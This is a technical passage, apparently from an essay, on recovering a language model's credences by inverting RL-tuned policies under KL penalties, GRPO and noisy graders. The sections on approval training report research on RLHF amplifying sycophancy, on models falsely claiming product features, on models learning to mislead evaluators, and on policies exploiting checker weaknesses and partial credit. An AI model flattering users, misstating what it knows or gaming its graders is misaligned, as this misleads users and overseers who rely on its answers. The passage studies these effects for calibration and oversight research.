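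At β = 0.001, the value DeepSeek set for R1-Zero, the second answer's probability would be about 3 × 10^(−131) and the third's about 3 × 10^(−218). The algebra still works, but no practical number of attempts would produce either answer, so someone who could only count how often each answer appears would see only the first.

If the probabilities can be measured at all, a smaller β makes the recovered credences less sensitive to measurement errors, because the formula multiplies every log-ratio by β. Suppose the third answer's probability is estimated at twice its true value. At β = 0.2, the answer's recovered credence rises from 0.10 to 0.19. At β = 0.04, it rises only to 0.12. But the true probability is harder to estimate at β = 0.04, because it is only 0.0000015, compared with 0.028 at β = 0.2.

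#### Using the wrong value

Suppose training used β but the person doing the inversion uses a different value, β′. Every distance from 1/K is then multiplied by β′/β:

recovered c(a) = 1/K + (β′/β)(c(a) − 1/K).

For the policy trained with β = 0.2, the results are as follows:

| Assumed β | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.467 | 0.317 | 0.217 |
| 0.2 (correct) | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
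| 0.4 | 0.867 | 0.267 | −0.133 |

The order of the answers never changes, and the credences add up to 1 in every row, so checking the total would not reveal a wrong β. The β in the last row must be wrong because it gives a negative credence. For this policy, any assumed β above 0.286 makes the third credence negative, so the true β cannot be higher than that. This check cannot detect an assumed β that is too low, since a low value only moves the credences closer together.

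A wrong β also preserves the order between questions with the same number of answers, but it can change the order between questions with different numbers of answers. For example, suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in one of two answers to one question, and 0.55 in one of four answers to another. If the assumed β is twice the true value, the recovered credences are 0.70 and 0.85, which reverses their order. This matters to anyone who uses recovered credences to decide which questions to send to a person for checking.

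Final accuracy is a poor guide to β, as Dymetman shows for outputs that are either valid or invalid. For the best policy to produce valid outputs 90% of the time, β must be about 0.23 if the reference model does so 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it does so half the time. If the reference model already does so 90% of the time, β must be infinite, because with any finite penalty the reward would raise the rate.

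### If the reference model is already calibrated

The inversion normally requires the reference model, which a company may not have released. There is one situation where the tuned model alone is enough. Suppose the reference model was calibrated in the strong sense that q(a) = c(a) for every answer. The optimum then becomes π(a) = c(a)·e^(c(a)/β)/Z, and rearranging gives

(c(a)/β)·e^(c(a)/β) = π(a)Z/β.

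The left side has the form x·e^x. The Lambert function, W, reverses this form, so that W(y) is the number x for which x·e^x = y. The solution is therefore

c(a) = β·W(π(a)Z/β).

Z is still unknown, but the credences must add up to 1. Their total rises steadily with Z, so only one value of Z makes it 1, and a computer can find that value by trial and error.

If the reference model in the example had started at the credences 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the best policy at β = 0.2 would be about (0.889, 0.099, 0.012). Inverting this policy with Z = 10 gives credences that add up to 0.90, and with Z = 20 they add up to 1.14. At Z = 13.56 the total is 1, and the credences are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

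This formula is a direct calculation from the optimum, not a published result. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) contains the closest published result, for a reward equal to the logarithm of an output's probability under the reference model. The best policy for that reward is proportional to q raised to the power 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.2 that is the sixth power, so taking the sixth root of each final probability and rescaling would recover q. That reward measures only how typical an output is for the model, but in both cases the tuned policy contains enough information to reconstruct the original one.

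The assumption that q = c is demanding. Korbak and colleagues mention evidence that larger pretrained models have well-calibrated uncertainty estimates, but a model's answer probabilities also reflect habits of writing. In the original example, where the reference model started at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the Lambert formula would return about (0.56, 0.29, 0.15) instead of the true credences. The third answer's credence would be almost 50% too high, and nothing in the output would reveal the mistake. Anyone who has a calibrated reference model can read the credences directly from q, so the formula is useful only when that model is unavailable.

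### If there is no penalty

Without a penalty, the inversion fails. Setting β to zero would mean multiplying infinite log-ratios by zero, which has no definite value. A perfect maximiser gives only the answer with the highest credence. If exactly one of K answers is correct, the credences add up to 1, so the highest must be at least 1/K, but an observer can learn nothing more about its size. For example, a policy that always gives the first of three answers could have credences of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) or (1, 0, 0).

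We learn slightly more from a perfect maximiser that gives two different answers, because the two must be tied for the highest credence. We can't learn anything further from how often it gives each one, since every mixture of the two earns the same expected reward. A penalty with a very small β would determine the mixture by keeping the two answers in their starting proportions.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this concentration on one outcome to the objective itself, and describes the KL penalty as counteracting it but needing careful tuning. It proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by the probability of that outcome, so rare successes get larger rewards. Without a penalty, this leads to a policy that produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. If the average reward for each answer is its credence, the policy's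 probabilities should match the credences without any inversion. The paper does not draw this inference, and because the method changes how the model is trained, it can't help recover credences from an existing model.

Real training without a penalty usually stops before the model is completely certain. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that stopping early also keeps a model close to its starting point, and that explicit KL penalties often make little difference by comparison. But it doubts that the result of Korbak and colleagues holds exactly for this implicit restraint. A model may have stopped at 95% only because the run ended, in which case there is no configured β to put into the formula.

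## Checking the reward: correctness, faulty graders and approval

The inversion recovers the differences between the answers' average rewards. These are differences between credences only if the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the training run rewarded short answers instead, the inversion would produce numbers that look just like credences but reflect the answers' length.

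Most real graders' verdicts correlate imperfectly with correctness. How much of the credence we can recover depends mainly on whether the grader's mistakes vary with the answer it is grading.

### Mistakes that affect every answer equally

Suppose a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability fp, its false positive rate, and rejects a right answer with probability fn, its false negative rate. If both rates are the same for every answer, an answer with credence c passes the check with probability

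(1 − fn)c + fp(1 − c) = fp + (1 − fp − fn)c.

The first term, fp, raises every answer's reward by the same amount, so it cancels when we rescale the probabilities. The factor 1 − fp − fn does not cancel. Statisticians call it Youden's index and write it as J, which has no connection with the objective J(π). It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. If exactly one of K answers is correct, the inversion returns

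1/K + J(c − 1/K),

so every credence comes out closer to 1/K than it should.

With fp = 0.1 and fn = 0.2, J is 0.7. If two answers have credences of 0.8 and 0.2, the checker accepts them 66% and 24% of the time. If the starting policy gives them equal probability and β = 0.2, the best policy gives the first answer 89% of the time, compared with 95% under a perfect checker. Inverting the 89% as if the checker were perfect gives a credence of 0.71, which is 0.21 above 1/2. Dividing that distance by J gives 0.3, so the corrected credence is 0.8.

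The policy depends on J and β only through the ratio J/β, so this run ends in the same policy as a run with a perfect checker and β = 0.29. Someone who estimated β by fitting the formula to answers with known credences would get 0.29, and would correct for the checker's mistakes without knowing about them.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, make the correction during training instead. They replace each reward with (reward − fp)/J. In the example, an accepted answer gets 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14, so right answers average 1 and wrong ones average 0. They skip GRPO's rescaling of the rewards because it would undo this change.

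#### Estimating the error rates

Either correction requires the error rates, which are easy to misread. Cai, Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of a mathematics dataset in which over 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected were correct. They call this a false negative rate, but fn is the share of correct answers that the checker rejects, which also depends on how many answers it accepts. If all the accepted answers were correct and 38% of the rejected ones were too, fn would be 36% for a checker that accepted 40 answers out of 100 and 9% for one that accepted 80.

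To estimate fn, they have a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers. Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,000 answers, and the second model reviews 60 of the 600 rejected ones and overturns 15 of those rejections. At that rate, about 150 of the 600 were wrongly rejected, so fn is 150/(400 + 150), or about 27%. This assumes that every accepted answer was correct and that the second model makes no mistakes. Small errors in the estimate have little effect on the credence when J is large. If the true fn were 0.2, using 0.27 would move the credence in the example from 0.80 to 0.83.

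#### When the checker is worse than chance

The sign of J also decides whether training improves the model at all. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO without a KL penalty and found that training moves probability toward correct outputs when J is positive, has no overall direction when J is zero, and moves probability toward wrong outputs when J is negative. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems while flipping the checker's verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of 594 problems on its first attempt. After training, averaged over five runs, the results were:

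| fp | fn | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

Training with a checker that rejected 70% of correct programs still improved the model, but training with one slightly worse than chance left it almost unable to solve the problems.

Rad and colleagues predict that, without a KL penalty, noise slows training but doesn't change where it ends, as long as J is positive. Their runs were too short to confirm this. With a KL penalty, their analysis implies that the policy settles closer to the reference model as J falls toward zero, which broadly agrees with the shrinkage in the formula above.

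When J is zero, the inversion returns 1/K for every credence, and no correction can recover the lost information. When J is −0.1, a credence of 0.8 in one of two answers comes out as 0.47, which ranks that answer below the other. Dividing the difference from 0.5 by −0.1 would in theory restore the original credence, but it would also multiply any measurement error by ten.

### Mistakes that depend on the answer

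Real checkers make more mistakes on some kinds of answer than on others. A rule-based checker may reject 12/36 when its answer key has 1/3, but it will rarely make this kind of mistake with a whole number. Suppose a model's credences are 0.45 in a whole number and 0.55 in a fraction, and the checker rejects the fraction in 40% of the cases where the fraction is correct. With no other errors, the acceptance rates are 0.45 and 0.33, and the inversion returns 0.56 and 0.44. This reverses the order of the credences, and dividing by any single positive J would not correct it.

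Language models used as checkers have the opposite weakness, which is that they accept wrong answers. Cai, Wang and colleagues cite tests in which such checkers accepted between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. Training with such a checker would make that opening more common and raise the recovered credence of any answer that tends to come with it.

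Their corrections still improved training when they made the noise depend on content, but accuracy is a less demanding test than recovering credences. A model can become more accurate overall even if the inversion puts some of its answers in the wrong order.

### Rewarding approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards responses that people approve of, or that a model of their judgement predicts they will approve of. Many things besides correctness affect approval, so mistakes in the reward nearly always depend on the answer.

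Imagine that people ask a model whether paintings they own are by a famous artist or by a pupil, and mention that they hope for the artist. Among paintings the model cannot tell apart, 70% are by pupils. The credences are therefore 0.7 for answer A, "a pupil", and 0.3 for answer B, "the artist". But raters approve of A only 50% of the time and of B 80% of the time, because B is what the owner wants to hear. With equal starting probabilities and β = 0.2, the best policy gives A with probability

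1/(1 + e^((0.8 − 0.5)/0.2)) ≈ 0.18.

The inversion then returns a "credence" of 0.35 for A and 0.65 for B. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so nothing in the result suggests a problem.

The approval rates add up to 1.3 because raters can approve of both answers or neither, even though only one can be correct. We can therefore no longer find the formula's missing constant by assuming a total of 1. A developer who knows the tuned model's average approval, 0.745 here, can still calculate the constant by subtracting β times the KL divergence, which gives 0.702. Adding β times A's log-ratio then gives 0.50, which is A's true approval rate but still not a credence.

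To recover credences from approval rates, we need to know how often raters approve of each answer when it is right and when it is wrong. For example, they might approve of A 62% of the time when it is right and 22% when it is wrong, and of B 94% and 74% of the time. Credences of 0.7 in A and 0.3 in B would then give the approval rates of 0.5 and 0.8. But credences of 0.3 and 0.7 would give the same approval rates if raters approved of A 85% and 35% of the time, and of B 95% and 45% of the time. The policy would be identical in both cases, so we can't tell from it which answer has the higher credence.

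Most RLHF creates a further problem because it uses comparisons instead of approval rates. Raters choose the better of two responses, and developers fit a reward model, a network that scores each response, to predict their choices. In the common Bradley-Terry version, the difference between two scores is the logit of the probability that raters prefer the first response. If raters prefer a right answer to a wrong one 75% of the time, the scores differ by 1.10. If more careful raters prefer it 95% of the time, the scores differ by 2.94. The credences are the same in both cases, but with an even start the two-answer formula would return 1.05 and 1.97, both impossible because a credence cannot exceed 1. Dividing the scores by a large enough number would bring the results into range, but the comparisons alone do not determine that number.

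### What approval training does to answers

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse a bias like the one in the painting example. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what a user says or implies, even when it is false. They start from the same exponential formula, although they write β for the inverse of the penalty's weight. In the notation used here, training changes the probability of agreeing with the user by

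p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z,

where p is the reference model's probability of agreeing, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(reward/β) over its agreeing and disagreeing responses. In the painting example, p is 0.5, m₁ is 54.6, m₀ is 12.2 and Z is 33.4. Agreement therefore rises by 0.32, from 50% to 82%.

Because of the exponentials, responses with very high rewards count for much more than the rest. A few agreeing responses that score extremely well can make a model more sycophantic even if agreeing responses score lower on average. Shapira and colleagues report that rewards favouring agreement were common in their experiments and shifted the models' behaviour in every configuration they considered.

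They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its starting level. In the painting example, that penalty would be 0.3, and the policy would stay at 50/50. The inversion would then return 0.5 for each answer instead of 0.7 and 0.3. The penalty prevents the increase in sycophancy, but it doesn't make the reward track correctness.

#### Claims that the evidence contradicts

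*Machine Bullshit* compares what models claim with the information they have. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, used 1,200 shopping scenarios, each in three versions. The model's private information showed that a product had the feature the customer wanted, showed that it did not, or left this unknown. They compared Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. For Llama-3-8b, the share of responses claiming that the product had the feature changed as follows:

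| The model's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Increase in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 6 times |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% | 21 times |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 16 times |

The last column is calculated from their percentages. Training raised the odds of a positive claim far more when the claim was false than when it was true. Because the inversion uses the change in odds, it would return a higher "credence" that the feature was present when the model had been told it was absent than when it had been told the feature was present. A credence that rises when the evidence is against the claim does not measure belief in it. This is only a rough check, since the percentages are averages over many scenarios and nobody has shown that training reached the optimum.

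Liang and colleagues also asked the models multiple-choice questions about the products and used the probability of the reply's first token as a measure of internal belief. They conclude that RLHF did less damage to these beliefs than to the models' willingness to report them. Their index of the gap, 1 minus the strength of the correlation between belief and claim, rose by 0.285 on a scale from 0 to 1. If they are right, some of the credence survives inside the model, but the log-ratios of its claims are a poor measure of it.

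Four kinds of misleading language, including vague qualifiers and true statements that leave out something essential, rose by 27% to 58% in the shopping scenarios but by only about 4% to 10% on two broader sets of questions. The shopping scenarios also created an unusually strong incentive to mislead, because the customer would be happiest to hear that the cheapest product had the feature.

#### Evaluators who become easier to mislead

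An earlier experiment tested whether approval training changes the raters' error rates. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then judged the models' outputs on 250 questions per task, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Depending on the setup, RLHF raised approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The evaluators' false positive rate, measured on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, rose in all three setups:

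| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Someone who measured fp before training and used it to correct the inversion afterwards would therefore have the wrong value.

This can happen even if the raters' standards stay the same. Suppose we change the painting example so that half of the reference model's B responses are plain, with 60% approval, and half are flattering, with 100% approval. B's average approval is still 80%. With β = 0.2, training makes 88% of the B responses flattering, which raises B's average approval to 95%. B is still as likely to be wrong as before. Training also lowers the recovered credence for A from 0.35 to 0.31, because the flattering responses gain more than B's average approval would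 predict.

In the programming task, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. Wen and colleagues chose this to imitate evaluators, who wrote only a few simple tests of their own. This was still a right-or-wrong reward from an automatic checker. Automatic grading therefore does not by itself protect the inversion, which is at risk whenever a wrong answer can earn the reward by having the features the checker tests for.

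In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code for these experiments and found that the reward models for the question-answering task were never given the passage. The model being trained was given so little of it that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered. When they switched to a newer model, supplied the full passages and had the model reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% in the one setup they reran, and training no longer raised the reward while lowering accuracy. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the programming experiment, although they found that its inputs had been shortened too.

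This is a serious objection to treating the 2024 figures as typical of RLHF. A reward model without access to the passage can score an argument on little except how convincing it sounds, so the experiment came close to rewarding persuasion alone. The measured shift in false positives still shows what can happen when graders lack the information they need. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and doubt only that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in normal training.

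### Can approval stand in for correctness?

Their result also supports the best defence of approval rewards, which is that approval may be close enough to correctness if raters are careful, have all the information they need and are judging questions that are easy to check. Suppose raters approve of 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, whatever the answer is, which makes them no worse than many automatic checkers. Then J is 0.9, and a credence of 0.7 in one of two answers comes out as 0.68 even without correction.

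Even biased approval can be corrected if we know the bias. If raters approve of answer a with probability g(a) when it is right and w(a) when it is wrong, and their overall approval rate for it is v(a), then

c(a) = (v(a) − w(a))/(g(a) − w(a)).

For answer A in the painting example, this gives (0.50 − 0.22)/(0.62 − 0.22) = 0.7. For answer B, it gives (0.80 − 0.74)/(0.94 − 0.74) = 0.3. These are the correct credences, but recovering them requires a lot of data.

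The raters have to judge each response separately, because comparisons alone do not give approval rates. Measuring the rates also requires knowing which of the rated answers are correct, either from an answer key or from experts with plenty of time. Each kind of answer that raters might treat differently, such as answers that agree with the user and answers that don't, needs one rate for right answers and one for wrong answers. Estimating each rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 400 rated answers. Since training changes which arguments a model uses, the measurements also have to account for how approval varies among responses with the same answer.

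The calculation is most sensitive to estimation errors for answers that raters like whether or not they are right. For answer B, the denominator is only 0.2. Estimating w(B) as 0.70 instead of 0.74 would change the recovered credence from 0.3 to 0.42.

A more basic difficulty is that a developer with this many answers marked right or wrong could count how often each kind of answer is right, and would not need the inversion. The correction is worth the effort only if the approval rates from a small marked sample also hold for many unmarked questions. That is plausible for questions of the same type and difficulty, but the experiments above give good reasons to check it.

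### Rewards with several parts

Developers often add other rewards to correctness, such as DeepSeek's reward for format. If outputs are equally likely to be in the right format whatever their answer, the extra reward cancels. Otherwise it distorts the recovered credences. Suppose the reference model uses the right format in 90% of outputs that end in one answer and 60% of those that end in the other. If the two rewards have equal weight and β = 0.2, the recovered credence in the first answer would be 0.04 too high.

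A bonus for correct formatting is easy to correct for, unlike flattery, because a program can check the format of every output. If we count only the correctly formatted outputs from the tuned and reference models, they all have the same bonus, so it cancels. We can also remove a known length penalty by multiplying each output's tuned probability by e^(penalty/β) before adding up the outputs for each answer. This reverses the penalty's effect at the optimum.

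Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, compare a reward for passing every test with a reward for the fraction of tests passed. The expected value of the all-tests reward is the chance of passing them all, which is a credence in correctness as far as the tests cover it. With partial credit, the expected reward can be high even when the answer is certainly wrong.

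They show this with a programming exercise. The program has to replace multiples of 3 and of 11 with certain words, use a combined word for multiples of both, and pass tests on the numbers from 1 to 60. At one point in training, a policy rewarded for the fraction of tests passed was passing 98.07% of them on average, but had only a 0.03% chance of passing the test for 33, the one number in the range that is a multiple of both. A program that fails only that test earns 0.983, so the inversion would put it just 0.017 below a fully correct program.

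Rubrics score a response on several criteria and usually combine the scores into a weighted sum. If the criteria include accuracy, clarity and tone, the inversion recovers only the expected total. A developer who kept the separate scores could subtract those unrelated to accuracy. But if a language model judges accuracy, its scores may have the same biases as human approval.

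## Matching the formula to the training algorithm and finding the effective beta

The inversion assumes that training maximised expected reward minus β times KL(π, q). GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, optimises a slightly different objective, so the same policy implies a different credence.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, exactly one of which is right. The reference model answers A 60% of the time, the tuned model answers A 90% of the time, and β is 0.2. The textbook formula gives a credence of 0.68 in A. If the model was tuned with GRPO, the credence could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.83, depending on how many outputs GRPO sampled for each question.

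### How GRPO differs from the textbook objective

GRPO samples a group of outputs for each question. An output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four of 16 outputs are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right output has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If 15 of the 16 are right, the advantages are 0.26 and −3.87. If all 16 earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and only the penalty affects the update.

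Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the reward when a model nearly always gives the same answer. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that this is equivalent to multiplying β by the standard deviation. For a policy split 90/10, the standard deviation is 0.3, so a β of 0.2 acts like 0.06.

GRPO's penalty is also different. For each sampled output, it is

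q/π − ln(q/π) − 1.

The average of this quantity over outputs drawn from the policy is exactly KL(π, q). But the training software differentiates the formula only for the outputs it has sampled, and does not account for how changing the policy changes which outputs are sampled. Vojnovic and Yun show that the result is the gradient of KL(q, π), the divergence with the two distributions swapped. They say it is unclear whether GRPO's designers intended this.

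The direction of the KL divergence matters most when a policy is close to giving an answer zero probability. As the policy moves from an even split to complete certainty, the penalty under KL(π, q) rises by only 0.693, but the penalty under KL(q, π) grows without limit. GRPO's penalty therefore discourages the last steps toward certainty more strongly.

### The policy that GRPO leaves unchanged

Vojnovic and Yun look for a stationary policy, meaning one that is already the best response to outputs sampled from itself. They leave out clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can move each probability. Since the advantages in a group add up to zero, their condition simplifies to

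expected advantage of a = β(1 − q(a)/π(a)),

or equivalently

π(a) = q(a)/(1 − advantage/β).

This replaces the exponential in the textbook formula with a much gentler function. With β = 0.2, an answer with an expected advantage of −1 keeps a sixth of its starting probability.

In a group of two, the advantages are +1 and −1 if one output is right and the other wrong, and zero otherwise. If the credence in A is c, then A beats B on a fraction c of look-alike questions and loses on the rest, a margin of 2c − 1. The condition for two answers becomes

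2c − 1 = β(π − q)/(π(1 − π)).

In the example, the right side is 0.2 × 0.3/0.09 = 0.67, so c is 0.83.

#### Larger groups

DeepSeek sampled 16 outputs per question, not two. The result for very large groups follows from the same condition, but the derivation here is a direct calculation, not a published result.

Suppose A is right for a fraction c of the questions that the model cannot tell apart. Every group belongs to a single question, so the checker marks all its outputs against the same key. When A is right, the average reward in a large group is π, the standard deviation is √(π(1 − π)), and A's advantage is √((1 − π)/π). When B is right, A's advantage has the same size but is negative. The expected advantage of A is therefore

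(2c − 1)√((1 − π)/π).

Setting this equal to β(1 − q/π) gives the credence for large groups. If a developer keeps the division by the standard deviation but uses a penalty that really does follow KL(π, q), the gap between the expected advantages of A and B has to equal β(logit π − logit q) instead. The example then has four possible readings:

| Training method | Formula for c | Credence in A |
|---|---|---|
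| Textbook objective | 1/2 + (β/2)(logit π − logit q) | 0.68 |
| GRPO, groups of two | 1/2 + β(π − q)/(2π(1 − π)) | 0.83 |
| GRPO, large groups | 1/2 + β(π − q)/(2√(π(1 − π))) | 0.60 |
| Large groups, KL(π, q) penalty | 1/2 + (β/2)√(π(1 − π))(logit π − logit q) | 0.55 |

The same calculation for groups of exactly 16 gives 0.62, which is close to the large-group value.

The large-group formula also extends to more than two answers. If s(a) stands for √(π(a)(1 − π(a))), then

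c(a) = s(a)·[S + β(1 − q(a)/π(a))],

where S is whatever number makes the credences add up to 1. In the earlier three-answer example with β = 0.2, the textbook inversion returned credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If large-group GRPO had produced the same policy, they would be 0.56, 0.39 and 0.05.

#### Does only the ranking matter?

Vojnovic and Yun find that with two answers and large groups, the final policy depends on β, the starting probability and which answer has the higher expected reward, but not on how much higher it is. That would make it impossible to recover credences from the policy. With q = 0.6 and β = 0.2, their formula gives A a probability of 99.4% whether the credence in A is 0.51 or 0.99.

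This follows because they calculate the standard deviation from how much the answers' expected rewards vary across outputs. With expected rewards of 0.51 and 0.49, both the difference in reward and the standard deviation are tiny. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation cancels the size of the difference and leaves only its sign.

Their calculation is correct if each answer always earns the same reward. But when the answer key varies across look-alike questions, the rewards in each group are ones and zeros, not 0.51 and 0.49, and their standard deviation is √(π(1 − π)) whatever the credence is. Dividing by it therefore doesn't cancel the factor 2c − 1. A credence of 0.51 leads to a policy of about 65%, and a credence of 0.99 leads to one of about 99.4%.

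### Policies that do not settle

A stationary policy is useful for the inversion only if training reaches it and stays there. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studies this for questions with a fixed answer key. He assumes that the penalty follows KL(π, q) and that each round of training finds the best policy for the current advantages before calculating new ones. If p is the success rate after one round, the rate after the next is

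1/(1 + ((1 − q)/q)·e^(−1/(β√(p(1 − p) + ε)))),

where q is the reference model's success rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

With q = 0.5 and β = 2, the success rate rises from 50% to 73%, then 75.5%, then 76.2%, and settles at 76.5%. With β = 1, it rises from 50% to 88%, then 96%, then 99.3%, and then almost exactly 100%. As the policy becomes more certain, the standard deviation falls, which weakens the penalty and makes the policy more certain still.

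Mroueh proves that every fixed point of this recurrence lies above the starting success rate, but there can be more than one, and the recurrence does not converge from some starting points. With β = 5 and a starting rate of 0.1%, for example, the success rate jumps to 35%, falls back to 0.15%, and keeps oscillating.

If the answer key varies, the 1 in the exponent becomes 2c − 1, which gives the last formula in the table. The credence of 0.55 in that row has two balance points, at 90% and about 96%. A policy that starts at 60% stops at 90%, but one that gets above 96% continues to certainty. For credences above about 0.56, neither balance point exists and the policy always goes to certainty. In groups of 16, the advantages are bounded, so a balance point still exists, but for a credence of 0.7 it would be at 99.97%. GRPO's own penalty avoids the problem because it leaves a single, stable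 balance point between q and 1.

Mroueh also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small open model, on grade-school mathematics with β = 0.1. Its average success rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. The rate rose quickly to 100% on some questions, oscillated on others, and barely moved on those the reference model never solved. The average gap between these rates and the fixed points shrank during training until it reached a floor, which he attributes to computational and statistical errors.

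With β = 0.1, the recurrence predicts a success rate of almost 100% on any question that the reference model answers correctly even 1% of the time. The shortfall on the test questions does not refute the theory, because the model had not trained on them and the run made only one pass through the training set. But inverting the policy as if it had reached a fixed point would have given badly wrong credences.

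### Where the code puts the penalty

You can't tell which divergence a run penalised from the algorithm's name alone. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares two common ways to estimate the divergence from sampled text. For each token, K1 is ln(π/q), and K3, which GRPO uses, is q/π − 1 − ln(q/π). Both are correct on average, and K3 usually varies less from sample to sample.

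The code can use either estimate in two places. It can subtract the estimate from the reward, as a plain number, so that outputs far from the reference model earn less. Or it can add the estimate to the loss, the quantity the software differentiates to find the next update. Shah and colleagues worked out the effect of each combination and tested them on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with β between 0.05 and 1:

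| Penalty | What it does on average | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Penalises KL(π, q), as in the textbook | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Nothing | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Follows neither divergence | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss (GRPO) | Penalises the swapped divergence, token by token | Stable |

Using K1 in the loss is the most dangerous case for the inversion. Its average gradient is zero, so a run with β = 0.1 in its configuration file gets extra noise but no penalty. The inversion would still return numbers for such a run, even though it assumes a penalty was applied.

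In the experiments, K1 in the reward also produced more accurate models than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, the average relative improvement for Qwen was about 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training subject. For Llama it was 16% and 4%. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend K1 in the reward as the default. This would also suit the inversion because it restores the exponential formula. They list the settings for it in three popular libraries, verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL.

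The K3 term in the loss compares the policy with the reference model token by token on text the policy generated. Vojnovic and Yun treat each output as a single choice, so their condition is exact for one-token answers but only approximate for long reasoning.

Many large runs are also asynchronous, so the model learns from outputs generated by a slightly older version of itself. In that case, none of the four combinations follows the gradient of KL(π, q) exactly.

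K1 in the reward also works badly with GRPO if the code subtracts the penalty from the reward and then divides the result by its standard deviation. If all outputs with the same answer have the same log-ratio, a group has at most two different scores, and the division removes the size of the difference between them. For any credence above one half, the policy then moves toward A until the penalty cancels the reward for a right answer. At that point, the textbook inversion returns a credence of 1, whether the true value is 0.55 or 0.95. Shah and colleagues avoided this problem by using a method that only subtracts an average.

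A developer can recover the textbook formula by using K1 in the reward and not dividing by the standard deviation. Subtracting the group's average shrinks the reward and the penalty by the same factor, so β keeps its configured value. If the code keeps the penalty separate from the reward, only the reward shrinks. Vojnovic and Yun show that it is multiplied by 1 − 1/G for groups of size G. With 16 outputs, a configured β of 0.2 would act like about 0.213.

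### The values developers choose

Published values of β differ by a factor of a thousand or more, and many recipes have no KL penalty. *Through the Valley* (2025), which trained small models on long chains of reasoning, set β to 0.0001. *DeepTool* (2026), a method for models that use tools while they reason, includes a KL term in its stated objective but lists the coefficient as 0.0. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes DAPO, a popular refinement of GRPO, as removing the penalty. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also omits it, citing earlier findings that this improves performance and exploration.

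| Training run | β | Details that affect the inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Mroueh | 0.1 | One pass through the training set |
| Shah and colleagues, asynchronous runs | 0.005 | Outputs came from older versions of the policy |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero | 0.001 | Reference model replaced every 400 steps |
| *Through the Valley* | 0.0001 | Penalty in the loss |
| *DeepTool* | 0 | No penalty to invert |
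| DAPO | None | No penalty to invert |

DeepSeek used the same β and the same 400-step schedule when it repeated the R1-Zero training on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, according to *DeepSeek-R1*.

Library defaults are another source of values for β. Vojnovic and Yun give 0.04 as the default in Hugging Face's TRL library in early 2025. They show that, with a fixed answer key and large groups, the right answer's final probability is at least 1/(1 + β²), which is 99.8% when β is 0.04. Defaults can change between versions, so only the configuration of the actual run is a safe source.

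A small β is less of an obstacle under GRPO than under the textbook formula. With a credence of 0.7, β = 0.001 and a policy that starts evenly split between two answers, the odds against the less likely answer would be e^400 to 1 at the textbook optimum. At GRPO's stationary policy with 16 outputs per question, that answer would still appear once in roughly 3,000 attempts. This figure comes from the condition above, so it assumes that training reaches the stationary policy before anyone replaces the reference model.

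### How the effective beta drifts from the configured one

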